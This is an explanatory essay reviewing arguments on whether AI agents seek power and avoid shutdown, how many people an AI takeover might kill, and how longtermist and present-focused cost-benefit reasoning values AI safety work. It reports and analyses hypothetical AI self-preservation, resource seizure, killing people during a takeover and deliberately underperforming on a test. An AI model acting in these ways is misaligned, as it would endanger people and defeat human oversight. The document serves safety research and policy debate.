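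In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with three spots and stay on whichever it likes. Four different rewards are assigned at random, one to each spot and one to being off. An agent that cares about the long run ends up wherever the reward is highest. Being off has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible assignments, so in the other 18 the agent should avoid shutdown. If the room had 999 spots, being off would be best in only one of every thousand assignments.

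The theorem generalises this. Suppose that everything an agent could do after choosing B has a counterpart among the things it could do after choosing A, and that it can't reach either set of states in any other way. Then, for any set of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states make A the best choice as make B the best. In this sense most goals favour keeping options open, and being switched off removes an agent's options.

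Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward the agent could collect starting from there, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about the future. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the rewards the agent might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2 and being in a room with $n$ spots has a power of $n/(n+1)$. A second spot therefore raises power from 1/2 to 2/3, but a thousandth spot adds only about a millionth. So by this measure, an agent can have a strong reason to avoid shutdown but very little reason to want a second galaxy.

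Turner and colleagues conjecture the step from avoiding shutdown to acquiring resources. They suggest that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when or why this would disempower anyone. They also point out that designers don't choose rewards at random.

Their theorem covers only agents that act perfectly, which real systems seldom do. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed that restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers a wide range of decision-making procedures that someone could redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, but had to assume a world divided into regions, with fixed rules for how resources spent at one step produce more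 at the next.

### Wanting power and wanting all of it

Gallow assumed that a superintelligence's desires were random and found that it would tend to keep its present desires, prefer actions that leave less to chance, and make choices that lead to more choices later. He found no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving itself or staying alive.

An agent could favour having more choices without favouring survival. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires would probably pull the trigger. Gallow also points out that a bias can be real and still make little difference. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they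 are very unlikely to pick either.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorem supports. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, the case for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it, not just that they would find it useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because they may give some weight to the welfare of foreigners.

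Thorstad also attacks the way the theorem counts options. Suppose engineers replaced the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorem would imply that most goals favour going there, and the shutdown problem would be easy to solve. The obvious reply is that a clever agent would see that all those states amount to the same thing. But then we can't infer much about what the agent wants from the number of states, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too.

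His remaining objection is that shuffled goals may not be ones an agent could easily have had. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible set of values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with it. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of wicked arrangements without making him more likely to commit a crime. Training also makes some goals far more likely than others, so counting every arrangement equally is a poor way to predict which goals a trained system will have.

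This is a good objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training produces safe goals. Thorstad relies on that claim without adequately proving it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle view. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, with a wider range of probabilities. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with almost any preferences would choose it. But often neither of two positions is better in this way, and the choice depends on the agent's goals.

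Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the rest at 1/12. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Which position offers more power therefore depends on how many outcomes would satisfy the agent.

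Tarsney finds one important exception. Nearly every agent with any preferences would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, even if getting it required considerable sacrifice or risk. So the general argument is most useful for predicting behaviour when a system has a good chance of taking complete control, which is also the case that worries people most.

An agent with complete power over the solar system could still keep the Earth exactly as it is, because controlling matter doesn't require consuming it. None of these results shows that a superintelligence would want unlimited matter. Whether it would depends on whether its goals resemble the milk errand, the planner or the paperclip maximiser, and therefore on how developers train it.

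### What trained systems have done

Some trained systems have gathered things they didn't need. Thorstad describes an agent that had learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were abundant and then cut down whole forests elsewhere. Both had learned to pursue for its own sake something that was merely useful in training, and a more capable system might come to pursue resources in the same way. But these agents were very simple and had narrow experience, and Thorstad thinks systems trained on nearly all human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes.

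Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it could recognise a bad plan, but is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power. Thorstad acknowledges that a system aiming to disempower people would have no reason to tell us.

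Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from another OpenAI model, o1. During a computer security exercise, part of the test failed to start, and the model kept looking until it found another way to get the answer. That is good evidence of persistence, but the model was still pursuing its assigned task and was not building up resources for later.

Gallow concludes that the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone, and calls for careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want. One useful experiment would be to give agents a task along with spare money and computing time, and record how much they took beyond what the task required. The case for unlimited appetites for resources would be stronger if more capable agents took more, even when the extra didn't help with the task, and weaker if they took only what they needed. However, a system that recognised the test might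 deliberately take less.

### Seventy-seven dollars of sunlight

Suppose now that a superintelligence does want everything. It surrounds the Sun with collectors, and people survive only if it leaves a gap for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius $r$, about $6.4 \times 10^6$ metres, on a sphere whose radius is the distance $d$, about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ metres. Its share of the sunlight is

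$$\frac{\pi r^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{(6.4 \times 10^6)^2}{4\,(1.5 \times 10^{11})^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Some people who want faster AI development argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no reason to bother with the Earth. Yudkowsky replies by comparing the Sun's output to the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. On that scale, the Earth's share of sunlight is $77. Arnault can afford to give you $77, but that doesn't mean he will. He could make about two billion gifts of that size before running out of money, but there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

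Yudkowsky doesn't think people could buy the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. In his example, the country of Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries have the same food as before, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. But the calculation assumes that Sylvania will go on existing. Freedonia would do better to take Sylvania's land if it could do so and make more with it than it gained from trade.

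The comparison with Arnault is weaker than the argument it illustrates. Several readers pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put the total at about $100 million, a share of his fortune more than a million times larger than the Earth's share of the Sun's light. Another said that people would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. Someone else imagined begging a future model, GPT-100, to spare the Earth. The model answers that every earlier model would then want a planet too, and that humans did little to preserve the Neanderthals.

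Yudkowsky, however, was answering only people who thought the size of the solar system would protect us even if the AI didn't care about us at all. He is right that it wouldn't, because the AI would need some reason to spare the Earth even if doing so took very few of its resources. He also observes that if the AI did care, we wouldn't need the solar system to be large. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, though growing food would take much more.

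### What slight kindness would buy

Before Yudkowsky's post, Paul Christiano guessed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from avoiding a delay, because keeping the Earth habitable might slow industrial growth by about a month. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference about whether people live or die would matter more than the resources.

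He thought such a preference quite likely. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. An AI might similarly care a little about the civilisation that created it. Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent, but thought complete indifference was a less likely cause than three others:

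- AI systems at war with each other might need to grow fast or seize what people have.
- A weak AI might have to kill many people to win.
- An AI might have some specific wish that people stood in the way of, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

Soares replied that an AI might well care about something a bit like humans, but would then probably build an improved imitation of us and let the originals die. He counts that as killing us. An AI that cared slightly about the wrong thing could also lead to fates worse than death. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought people too rarely mentioned this when they discussed AI keeping us alive.

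Another difficulty is that even a billionth of the reachable universe is a lot. At the rate one of Jessica Taylor's readers estimated, a month's delay would put about $1.7 \times 10^{-11}$ of the reachable universe out of reach, a fraction within Christiano's range. By the usual estimates of the number of reachable galaxies, that is nearly half a galaxy, or more than a hundred billion stars.

An agent with logarithmic returns, like the planner, would find half a galaxy a trivial loss if it expected to own tens of billions of galaxies. An agent that values every star equally would give up half a galaxy only if it valued humanity more than everything it could do with those stars. So whether a slight preference is enough depends on what "slight" means. Christiano has in mind an agent that would give up a tiny fraction of whatever it has, as people do. An agent might instead prefer a world with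 people to the same world without them, but still give up the people for one more star.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned these considerations into rough probabilities in its 2025 *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He assumes that a takeover has succeeded and asks how many people now alive would die. He counts someone as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

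He starts with industrial expansion, which would kill everyone unless the AI had a reason to keep people alive. Keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Preserving the Earth itself would mean giving up more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might mean giving up a trillionth. An AI with very little concern for us might therefore boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

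The AI might want to spare people because of preferences it picked up in training, or because someone else would reward it, such as aliens it might one day meet who cared about us. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade as a possible reason, in which two parties that can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. All of this is speculative, and the trades work only if the AI takes such possibilities seriously.

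He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to spare people, and 20 per cent likely that a small motive would fail. It could fail because the AI was impatient, because rival systems were racing each other, or because the AI never got round to such a minor priority, as often happens in human organisations. This gives

$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.68,$$

or about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He improves the odds slightly because the AI might care a good deal more than that, or might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

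An AI might also kill people during the takeover itself, either because they could stop it or to hold on to power it had only partly secured. Failed takeover attempts by other AI systems could kill many people too. A slight preference for human survival wouldn't prevent much of this, because sparing people during a takeover would risk the AI's whole future rather than a billionth of it. Weaker systems would probably kill more people, since they would find it harder to win without doing so. But an AI might spare people to keep human allies while it still needed them.

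| Cause | Chance of extinction | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill or transform people | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people on average |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% of people on average |

Greenblatt reaches the final figure by adding the 25 per cent chance of extinction to the deaths he expects otherwise. If humanity survives, he thinks about 35 per cent of people would die on average, so the total is $0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$. With eight billion people alive, that is about four billion deaths.

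He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the numbers should be read that way. A participant in the earlier discussion of Soares's post at different times put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, a third and 20 per cent.

Greenblatt's estimate for industrial expansion depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance it gives to the AI caring at least a little about humans. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. The commenter assigned about 1 per cent to preferences from training, because people who managed to instil real concern for humans would probably have prevented the takeover too, another 1 per cent to trade with humans in other branches of the universe, and 5 to 10 per cent to dealings with aliens. If 15 per cent replaces 85 in Greenblatt's calculation,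 the chance that kindness saves people from industrial expansion falls from 68 per cent to 12, and extinction becomes by far the most likely result of a takeover.

The commenter also gave the example of an AI that cares slightly about people. It loses one unit of value for each person it kills, and a star is worth 1,000 units to it. The lives of eight billion people are then worth eight million stars, so the AI would leave us the Sun. The commenter thought it would also slow its expansion for us, but if it loses more than a hundred billion stars by waiting a month, it would wait only about two minutes. It could still save people by sheltering them, or by building most of its industry away from the Earth, if that delayed it less.

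### Whether the estimates should change anyone's plans

Greenblatt says moderate disagreements here are "not very action-guiding". He doesn't think people should act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90 per cent of humanity rather than 25 per cent, or if they think extinction is 90 per cent likely rather than 10 per cent. In either case humanity would lose control of its future.

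He is right for anyone deciding whether to help prevent a takeover. Suppose a project lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. On average, it saves 20 million lives if a takeover would kill a quarter of humanity, and 72 million if it would kill 90 per cent. Few other projects could save even 20 million lives.

The estimates matter more to someone weighing the harm of delay. A year's delay in building superintelligence could lead to at most about 60 million deaths, the number of people who die in a year. If only people alive now are counted, the delay would be worthwhile on the lower estimate if it reduced the chance of a takeover by 3 percentage points. On the higher estimate, a reduction of 0.8 points would be enough. Two people who disagreed only about these estimates could therefore disagree about a pause.

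They also affect the choice between safety projects. If most deaths would come from the struggle for control, preparing for pandemics and failed takeovers is worthwhile, even if it couldn't stop a successful takeover. If most would come from an AI's indifference after it took control, teaching AI systems a modest but reliable respect for existing people would be a better second line of defence. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths in failed attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run.

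They also affect what people can honestly tell the public. In the discussion of Soares's post, Carl Shulman argued that most people care much more about whether their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He said that telling them death is almost certain would mislead them if the real chance were closer to a half, just as it would be wrong for climate campaigners to say that missing an emissions target will kill everyone. Soares replied that his post covered only the case of an indifferent AI.

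Experiments could test how likely that case is. Researchers could give AI agents a goal and a budget, let them spend a little of it to avoid harming someone they hadn't been told to protect, and then increase the budget a thousandfold. If the agents kept spending the same fraction, Yudkowsky and Soares would have some reason to expect more mercy. If the amount stayed fixed, or if the concern disappeared as training made the agents more capable, Christiano and Greenblatt would have reason to expect less. Better estimates of how much keeping the Earth habitable would slow industrial growth would also help, since an AI would lose 120 times as much from a ten-year delay as from the one-month delay Christiano and Greenblatt have in mind.

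## Whether the priority of AI safety depends on cosmic stakes

An AI takeover that killed half of humanity would kill about four billion people. Longtermists regard even that as a small part of what could be lost, because far more people could live in the future than are alive today. If those future lives are the main reason to work on AI safety, anyone who doubts that they count has much less reason to support it. We can test whether the case depends on future lives by estimating the value of the same piece of safety work with and without counting them.

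### One sum, worked twice

Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. If only the eight billion people alive now count, it saves on average

$$0.01 \times 8 \times 10^9 = 8 \times 10^7$$

lives, or 80 million.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, list several estimates of how many future people there could be. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives a century, there will be $10^{14}$ more people. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, there could be $10^{36}$, and if digital minds fill it, $10^{45}$. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, they conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least $10^{24}$. With that figure, the project saves $10^{22}$ lives, more than 100 trillion times as many as before.

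Most of the gap between $10^{14}$ and $10^{45}$ future lives comes from settling space and running minds on computers. But future lives would outweigh present ones even without either, since one percent of $10^{14}$ is still a trillion.

The table shows how the two answers affect some imaginary proposals. It compares them with insecticide-treated bednets, which Greaves and MacAskill say save a life for about $4,000. The comparison uses their assumption that this price would hold however much people spent.

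| Proposal | If only people alive now count | If future people count too |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 billion to cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point | Yes. Bednets would save only 25 million lives. | Yes |
| Spend $1 trillion on the same cut | No. Bednets would save 250 million lives. | Yes |
| Spend $1 billion to cut the chance by one in a trillion | No. It would save less than a hundredth of a life. | Yes. It would save a trillion lives. |
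| Delay cures for every cause of death by ten years, for a one-point cut | No. Up to 600 million people would die waiting. | Yes |

A large reduction in risk at a moderate cost is worthwhile whether or not future lives are counted. Counting them changes the maximum worth spending, the smallest reduction worth pursuing and the longest delay worth accepting.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

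Governments could spend far more on preventing catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley reach this conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* using the method that US agencies use for road safety and pollution. The agencies infer the value of saving one life from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, or from how much extra they earn for dangerous work. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million.

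Shulman and Thornley consider catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. Using published estimates, they put the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent from AI, 3 per cent from engineered pandemics and 5 per cent from nuclear war. Together these imply that an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

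One proposed package includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. If it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it would save just over 180,000 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worthwhile even if only their benefits are counted.

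The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this estimate by asking the reader to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They think it would in five. The estimate is an informed guess, but the package would still break even if it reduced the risk by about 0.06 points.

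AI research and governance make up at most $10 billion of the package, and most of the rest goes on pandemics, so we can learn little about AI alone from the total. But by the same method, spending $10 billion on AI safety would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in 65,000.

The economist Charles Jones thinks the right amount is far larger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a simple rule for the share of national income $s$ that a selfish population should spend:

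$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V.$$

Here $\delta$ is the risk of extinction, $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 1 per cent for $\delta$, 180 for $V$ and 0.01 for $\eta$, the right side is 0.018, so $s$ is a little under 2 per cent. In Jones's full model, the optimal $s$ is 15.8 per cent with his standard settings, and at least 1 per cent in most of the cases he tried.

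For the United States, 1 per cent of GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. The amounts differ so much partly because nobody knows how much safety a given sum would buy. Jones assumes that spending a whole year's income would remove half the risk that money can remove. In his model, spending nothing can be best if the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

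Shulman and Thornley also think that a government guided by longtermism would lose voters' support, because it would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that these cuts would achieve little, since the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose a pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation. Halving either chance lowers the total risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but then halving the other removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

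That is a good practical argument, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who takes $10^{24}$ future lives literally. If ordinary policy left even a hundredth of a percentage point of avoidable risk, removing it would save an expected $10^{20}$ lives. Shulman and Thornley would let longtermists persuade people to pay for extra protection voluntarily. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually, enough for extensive refuges where survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild.

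### Why the larger number may be wrong

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that it is better for more happy lives to exist, but still finds that longtermists have exaggerated the value of preventing extinction.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over all future time with the risk in one century. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support $10^{16}$ future lives over a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth $10^8$ lives. This assumes that humanity, having escaped extinction once, lasts the full ten million centuries. If the risk in each century is $r$, the chance of that is

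$$(1-r)^{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

For this to reach even one in a hundred million, $r$ must be below about two in a million. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. Safety work done now can lower that risk, but it is unlikely to do much about dangers a million centuries away.

Another mistake is to ignore the dangers that a project leaves in place. If each century has $v$ lives and the risk $r$ never changes, cutting this century's risk by $f$ adds $fv/r$ lives on average. For the one-point project, with ten billion lives a century and a risk of 20 per cent, this gives

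$$\frac{0.01 \times 10^{10}}{0.2} = 5 \times 10^8,$$

or 500 million lives. That is about six times the figure for people alive now, not 100 trillion times.

Thorstad shows how much these two mistakes matter by correcting a published estimate for a $250 billion biosecurity programme. On its most favourable assumptions, the estimate put the cost of saving a year of life at 13 cents to $5. Including a 20 per cent background risk raises the cost to $50 to $200. If the programme lowers only this century's risk, the cost rises further, to $250 to $1,000. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

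The more dangerous someone thinks the future will be, the less they can expect to gain for distant generations by preventing one disaster. They can expect astronomical gains only if they believe the danger will soon fall and stay low. If the risk after this century were one in a thousand per century, the one-point project would save 100 billion lives. An aligned superintelligence might keep the risk that low, but that prediction needs its own evidence.

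The remaining mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Women in most rich countries now have too few children to keep the population steady, and birth rates are falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if women come to have 1.66 children on average, no more than 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born after today. One percent of that is at most 300 million lives. Even in a model where humanity spreads through the galaxy, he finds the case for preventing extinction becomes much weaker if each colony takes a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers.

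Digital minds might avoid this limit. Thorstad accepts that a digital population programmed to value expansion would be much more likely than humans to fill the available space. The largest numbers therefore depend on minds like those that transhumanists hoped to run on computronium.

Whether such minds would be conscious is disputed. Greaves and MacAskill say that leading theories in the philosophy of mind allow it, while Pearce thinks digital computers could never have a unified experience. Someone who gives digital consciousness a one in ten chance reduces the expected number of digital lives only tenfold. Someone who is sure it is impossible can still use Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $10^{36}$ biological people in the Milky Way, but has to explain why people with falling birth rates would fill a galaxy.

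A moral objection is that the future lives should not count at all. On the person-affecting view, a person who never exists has no claim on us, so the one-point project is worth only 80 million lives.

Thornley argues in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* that every version of the person-affecting view has implausible results. The problem arises because our choices affect who is born. Suppose a government uses up resources in a way that makes life worse in 200 years and also changes which couples meet. The people who live then would not have existed otherwise, so it is hard to say whom the policy harmed, although it seems clearly bad.

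Someone who sees no value in creating additional happy people can still care about the distant future. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, points out that Greaves and MacAskill can appeal instead to improving life for a large population that will exist anyway. This is a reason to care about how people govern the future, but a much weaker reason to prevent extinction.

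A very unlikely scenario can also dominate the expected total if it involves enough lives. Even a 0.01 per cent chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds $10^{32}$ expected lives, so the most extreme scenario outweighs all the likelier ones. Anyone who simply multiplies lives by probabilities must prefer cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion to saving 250,000 people for certain. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on a controversial assumption about very small probabilities.

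Someone who refuses to let tiny probabilities settle the matter can still support AI safety, since Carlsmith put the risk at more than 10 per cent. One researcher may reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, but lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight living people on average, which is a good result for a career.

### How long to wait for superintelligence

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom said that a small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people who already exist, and the delays he recommends are mostly between a few months and a few years.

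He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for an illness that will otherwise prove fatal. People alive now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once is then better than never launching it if the chance $x$ that it kills everyone satisfies

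$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which is true for any $x$ below 97 per cent.

This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent. If people cared 3 per cent less about each year than about the one before, it would be 44 per cent under Bostrom's equations, even with 1,400 years to gain.

Waiting is usually better than launching at once if researchers can use the time to make the system safer. In Bostrom's model, the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$. People die at a rate $m_0$, about 2.5 per cent a year, before the launch, and at a much lower rate $m_1$ after it. It is worth waiting as long as the fall in AI risk saves more people than die in the meantime, which gives a best delay of

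$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right).$$

If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, which lowers the risk to nearly 19 per cent. Someone with ten years to live should want to launch immediately, while someone with sixty should want to wait four years. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worst-off would shorten the delay, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

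If future generations count equally, ordinary deaths hardly affect the total, and the main reason not to wait is that something else might destroy civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this danger against the danger from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the other risks come to one in a thousand each year and a successful launch would end them. With the same 20 per cent starting risk, the best delay becomes 29 years, and the chance of disaster at launch falls to about 1 per cent. If waiting did no harm except to lose a billionth of the future's value each year, the best delay would be about 160 years. That is far longer than eight months, though nobody can count on safety improving steadily for that long.

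Based on more detailed models, Bostrom suggests a different kind of delay, in which developers move quickly until they have a finished system, then pause briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He suggests this timing because he expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have the finished system to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

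In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström considers Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. When Bostrom posted the paper on the discussion site LessWrong as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader worried that people would quote it to support accelerating AI while ignoring everything it leaves out. Bostrom replied that he was not defending the person-affecting view as correct, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible position. He also writes in the paper that it doesn't imply support for any particular policy.

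### When survival is not enough

Bostrom's 97 per cent is the tolerable chance of extinction. He thinks the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be as high as 100 per cent, because people might survive it. If a takeover would kill about half of humanity, as Greenblatt estimates, even a takeover that was certain to happen would pass the test, provided the survivors then lived for 1,400 healthy years. But a system that had seized power might not give them such lives.

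If only people alive now count, how bad an AI takeover would be depends on how many of them die and how the survivors live. If we consider only deaths, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves about 40 million lives. Lowering the chance of a pandemic that kills everyone by the same amount saves about twice as many.

Someone who cares about the cosmic endowment may reverse that order. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that if a pandemic killed every human, another species might eventually build a civilisation, or aliens might settle this part of the universe. A misaligned AI that filled space with worthless structures could prevent both.

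Forethought's series also argues that people who care about the long-term future have concentrated too much on survival. *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) treats the value of the future as the chance of avoiding catastrophe, $S$, multiplied by how good the future would then be, $F$, on a scale where 1 is about the best we could achieve. If $S$ is 0.8 and $F$ is 0.1, removing all risk of catastrophe would add $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, 36 times as much. Raising $F$ from 0.1 to 0.125 would be worth as much as making survival certain.

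The ratio of 36 depends on the guess that a surviving future would be only a tenth as good as it could be. If $S$ were 0.65 and $F$ were 0.5, the ratio would be 1.9. The ratio also measures the relative size of the two problems, not how much anyone can do about them, and Forethought accepts that its case is weakest on the second question. Researchers can test a method for controlling AI, but few people know how to make a civilisation choose well over billions of years.

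Most people alive today would be delighted with a world without poverty, disease or war. On this scale, though, that world might score close to zero, because a civilisation spread across many galaxies could contain far more of value. The argument for putting quality ahead of survival therefore depends on cosmic stakes much more than the argument for preventing extinction does.

It would also change what AI safety researchers try to build. An AI that always obeys its owners might keep everyone alive and still help a few people hold power permanently. Forethought wants advanced AI to accept correction, but also to have good values of its own and be willing to reflect on them. People who care only about the present also have reason to fear a dictator, but less reason to worry that a comfortable, peaceful society might waste most of the galaxy.

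The same is true of rules about who may claim resources in space. For people alive now, these rules mainly affect industry, since Earth already has more matter than they could use. But nearly all of the Sun's light misses Earth, and whoever claims it first might keep it. Forethought expects very little public demand for putting such resources to good use. It also admits work done now may prove irrelevant, because people and AI systems will know much more by the time anyone can settle other stars.

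The importance of digital minds' welfare depends only partly on cosmic stakes. If an AI system that exists today can suffer, its welfare already matters morally, even on a person-affecting view. The long-term future could greatly increase the number of minds affected. By Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, the Milky Way could support a billion times as many digital lives per century as biological ones, so the harm from a rule that let owners mistreat digital minds could outweigh everything that ever happened to humans. Forethought notes that people might refuse AI systems any rights out of self-interest.

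Thorstad concludes that anyone who wants vast numbers of digital minds may have reason to put the development and safety of those minds ahead of the safety of future humans. Someone who gives moral weight only to people alive now, or who doubts that a computer can feel anything, has no reason to accept that priority.
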